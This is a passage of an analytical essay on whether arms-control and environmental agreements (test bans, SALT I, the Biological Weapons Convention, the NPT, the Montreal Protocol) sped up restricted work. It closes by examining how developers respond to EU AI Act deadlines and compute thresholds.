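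The treaty did reduce fallout, because underground explosions release little radioactivity if the ground contains them. Tests also became smaller. The largest Soviet explosion in the atmosphere had a force of about 50 million tons of TNT, about ten times that of the largest underground test. France and China didn't sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

The United States had already begun moving its nuclear tests underground. It carried out its first fully contained underground test in 1957 and resumed underground testing in 1961. But the politics of the treaty strengthened this programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, would support the treaty only with four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better ways of detecting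 foreign tests. President Kennedy promised all four, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The first two safeguards committed the government to developing weapons faster by the methods the treaty still allowed. The military might have got much of this money without a treaty, since the Cold War was at its height. But later presidents would have found it harder to cut a programme promised to the Senate in return for its votes. The same could happen with AI if a government had to win over its army or its developers by promising them money for whatever an agreement still allowed.

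### Weapons research without explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and the treaty hasn't entered into force. The United States had already stopped testing in September 1992, and other countries have rarely tested since 1996. But American officials have accused China of a secret test in 2020, and President Trump has threatened to resume American tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*.

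Without test explosions, the United States needed another way to tell whether its ageing warheads would still work. In 1993, Congress ordered a programme for this, now called stockpile stewardship. President Clinton made the programme a condition of his support for the test ban. Scientists at the weapons laboratories simulate explosions on computers and check the simulations against old test data, laser experiments and small experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

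The simulations required far more computing power than the laboratories had, so the government paid companies to build more powerful computers. The first computer to perform a trillion calculations per second, ASCI Red, went to Sandia National Laboratories in 1996. The first to perform a quadrillion, Roadrunner, went to Los Alamos in 2008.

The list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which began in 1993, gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. The speed of the top machine grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year from June 1993 to November 1996, and about 2 a year from then until June 2008. That fits the idea that weapons programmes sped up supercomputing, but three and a half years is a short baseline. Chips were also improving for commercial reasons, and the fastest machine from 2002 to 2004 was a Japanese one for climate research.

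The treaty can't have caused all of this, because the American programme began three years before the treaty opened for signature. The end of testing mattered more, because it made a substitute valuable and the government was willing to pay for one.

### More warheads on the same missiles

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements known together as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. One restricted missile defences. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could have 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate limits for launchers on submarines. Neither agreement restricted the number of warheads on each missile.

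The number of American land-based missiles stayed at 1,054, but 550 of them were Minuteman IIIs by 1975, which carried three warheads each. The rest carried one each, for a total of 2,154 warheads. The Soviet Union began to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, and its largest could carry ten.

The United States began working on missiles with multiple warheads before SALT I, first testing them in 1968 and deploying them in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. SALT I restricted those defences, which removed one of the main reasons for extra warheads, yet the deployment continued. The agreement's freeze on missile launchers may have encouraged it, since adding warheads was now the easiest way to expand a missile force. Henry Kissinger, who led the negotiations for President Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about multiple warheads a few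 years earlier.

The talks also gave both countries a reason to start developing new weapons, partly as bargaining chips to trade away. After SALT I, Kissinger urged the Pentagon to develop a long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead, for this purpose. The military came to value the missile, and the United States eventually built more than 1,700 for its bombers. Better engines and guidance had made such missiles practical by then, so someone would probably have proposed them anyway, though perhaps later.

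Governments did trade away other bargaining chips. Nixon's government had justified its missile defence programme partly as a way to get Soviet concessions, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty reduced the programme to two sites. The United States built only one, in North Dakota, and closed it within months of completion.

As in 1963, the military's support came with conditions. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that he couldn't back SALT I unless Congress also paid for new weapons, including a missile submarine and a bomber. An AI agreement could produce bargaining chips too, because a government that expects to negotiate over the size of data centres has a reason to start building a very large one first.

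### A secret programme after a ban

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already ended its own offensive programme in 1969.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian biotechnology organisation and grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists tried to genetically engineer bacteria to resist antibiotics. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, after a senior scientist defected to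 Britain.

The timing suggests that the convention sped up the work it banned. A weapon becomes more valuable when rivals have given theirs up, so the convention may have increased the incentive to violate it. Some Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating.

But American scientists also showed in 1973 how to move genes between organisms. Leading Soviet biologists, who wanted money to catch up, told their government that the new techniques had military uses. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, so it might have expanded the programme even without the convention. The case is strong evidence that a ban without inspection can fail to slow a determined state, but weaker evidence that a ban speeds such a state up.

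### Whether civilian nuclear aid spread the bomb

Under some agreements, countries share a technology in the hope of controlling it. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed what became Atoms for Peace, under which the United States helped other countries use nuclear energy for civilian purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, applied this approach more widely. Member countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

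The same nuclear knowledge and equipment can serve civilian and military purposes. For example, India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor from Canada that used heavy water from the United States. This case alone doesn't show whether India was an exception.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk.

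His doctoral thesis, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, gives figures for an earlier version of the analysis. Each additional agreement raised a country's hazard, roughly its chance of starting a weapons programme at a given moment, by 11 percent. Having a long-term rival raised it by 868 percent, and having a developed industry by 325 percent. A single agreement therefore had a small effect by comparison, but the effects multiply in this kind of model. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it began its programme, and eight more agreements would raise the hazard by about 130 percent.

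The estimate depends heavily on what else the model includes. Without adjustments for wealth, rivalry and other factors, each agreement raised the hazard by less than 2 percent. The 11 percent estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use, though the result is stronger with a different list of weapons programmes.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power reactors and reached a very different conclusion. The last column of this table is calculated from his percentages and the number of cases.

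| Situation of the country, 1954–2000 | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor running | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 0.20% | 11 |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |

Miller estimated nine models of whether nuclear reactors affect a country's chance of starting a weapons programme, and found no statistically significant effect in any of them. In seven, reactors were associated with a lower chance. Countries that were building or running reactors seem more than twice as likely as others to start a programme, but they were also richer and more industrialised, and most of the models adjusted for such differences.

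With only 15 programmes in total, one country can change the result. Miller points out that Iran counts as one of the four in the last row, although work on its reactor had stopped during the war with Iraq, when its weapons programme began. If he leaves Iran out, the apparent effect shrinks and is no longer close to significant. He also acknowledges that, with so few programmes, his analysis could miss a moderate effect.

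Miller thinks reactors give a country technical help with building nuclear weapons but also make a weapons programme harder to hide and more expensive to pursue. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit power plants, and intelligence agencies watch them. American intelligence underestimated the progress of weapons programmes in 15 percent of its declassified assessments of countries with a nuclear energy programme, compared with 52 percent for countries without one. Countries pursuing weapons were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had an energy programme.

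Sanctions can hurt because most reactors need imported fuel. In 1977, Taiwanese officials discussed how to respond to American pressure over their nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to give in, because nuclear power would soon provide half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme soon afterwards, though its dependence on the United States for defence may also have been a reason.

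Fuhrmann and Miller differ mainly because Fuhrmann counted agreements, which could cover training, research reactors or materials, while Miller counted reactors that a country had at least begun to build. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Libya, Iraq and Syria, signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Those three pursued weapons, so they support Fuhrmann's finding, but Miller counts them as countries without an energy programme.

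Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a government that wants a bomb has a good reason to sign agreements for civilian nuclear help. Neither study can fully rule this out.

Both could still be right, because knowledge is easy to hide and impossible to take back, while a power plant is visible and needs foreign fuel. If so, giving countries access to a monitored data centre under an AI agreement would carry less risk than teaching them how to train frontier models.

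The NPT's promises and inspections have to be weighed against the help that came with them. In a 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu paired treaty members with similar non-members. They estimated that members had a 1.1 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.7 percent for non-members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes this as the most credible estimate so far, but expresses doubt that statistics can settle the question. Countries choose whether to join, and those that never wanted a bomb give up nothing by joining. Those that do want one have reason to hide their intentions, so researchers can't be sure that the countries they pair have the same ones.

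The historical record also suggests that inspections help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards. North Korea withdrew from the treaty before its first test. The treaty may therefore have slowed the spread of weapons overall, even if civilian nuclear cooperation sped it up in some countries. This evidence concerns the spread of nuclear weapons rather than how fast the most advanced ones improved, so the closest comparison is with AI spreading to more developers.

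### Chemicals that replaced CFCs

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators, foams and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The first version required a 50 percent cut by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete ban and added more chemicals. Production and use fell by more than 80 percent within a decade.

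Some commentators argue that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because companies already had substitutes for CFCs. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by tracking 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned them before and after 1987, and compared those counts with the counts for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone.

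| | Increase compared with similar chemicals | Increase by an alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 400% | 135% |
| Scientific articles | 500% | 180% |

The alternative method builds an artificial comparison from a weighted mix of the other chemicals. The two methods give estimates of very different sizes, but both show that research on substitutes sped up. The increase became statistically significant two to three years after the protocol.

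Patents on substitutes rose gradually after the signing of the agreement. Dugoua argues that if companies had already developed the substitutes and kept them secret until the agreement made them profitable, they would have filed patents immediately. Chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn whether they were toxic and how to use them in existing equipment. Patents rose about as much for chemicals that weren't used in consumer appliances, so public pressure on well-known brands probably doesn't explain the increase.

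The Montreal Protocol gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes for CFCs because it restricted trade with countries that didn't join. A company that developed a substitute could expect a large market without competition from cheap imported CFCs. As research made substitutes cheaper, governments could agree on stricter limits.

Governments wanted this acceleration because the substitutes did less damage to the ozone layer. But some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. Under a limit on AI training, the substitute for larger training runs would be better algorithms, which could bring the same dangers.

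### AI rules with dates and thresholds

No binding international agreement to slow AI exists. The closest case is the EU's AI Act, which has a start date that developers could try to act before and a compute threshold that they could try to stay under. But the Act doesn't limit the pace of development, and its requirements are far less burdensome than a halt would be, so developers have much weaker reasons to avoid them.

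The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the European market by then have until August 2027 to comply, so a developer could gain two years by releasing a model early. The best-known releases of that summer don't suggest a rush to beat that date. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

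These three releases are weak evidence. Opus 4.1 was an update of a model already on sale, so it may not have counted as new. OpenAI and Anthropic also had little to gain from hurrying, because the European Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026 and both companies had agreed to follow a code of practice that sets out how to comply.

Some companies have responded to European rules by leaving Europe out. Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, and its concerns were largely about privacy law. Such exclusions slow the spread of AI in Europe but not the development of the most advanced models.

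The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. Developers haven't treated this threshold as a limit. The research group Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that more than 30 models had already passed it. California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch estimates that xAI has passed that too.

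Some developers may still have kept smaller models just under a threshold. Economists look for this behaviour by checking whether cases bunch just below a limit. In France, for instance, many labour rules apply to companies with 50 or more employees, and researchers have found unusually many companies with 49. The same test is hard to run on AI models because developers rarely publish their training compute, and an outside estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model trained with 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations may then look the same as one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵.

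A model can also fall below a threshold for other reasons. DeepSeek-R1 used less than half the compute that would trigger the extra European duties, but DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and attributed this to OpenAI putting more emphasis on the later stages of training. Anyone who looked only at total compute could mistake a change of method for an attempt to avoid regulation.

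The Commission is in a better position to find out. Developers have to notify it only when a model reaches the threshold, but it can ask for the technical documentation of models just below, which has to state their training compute.
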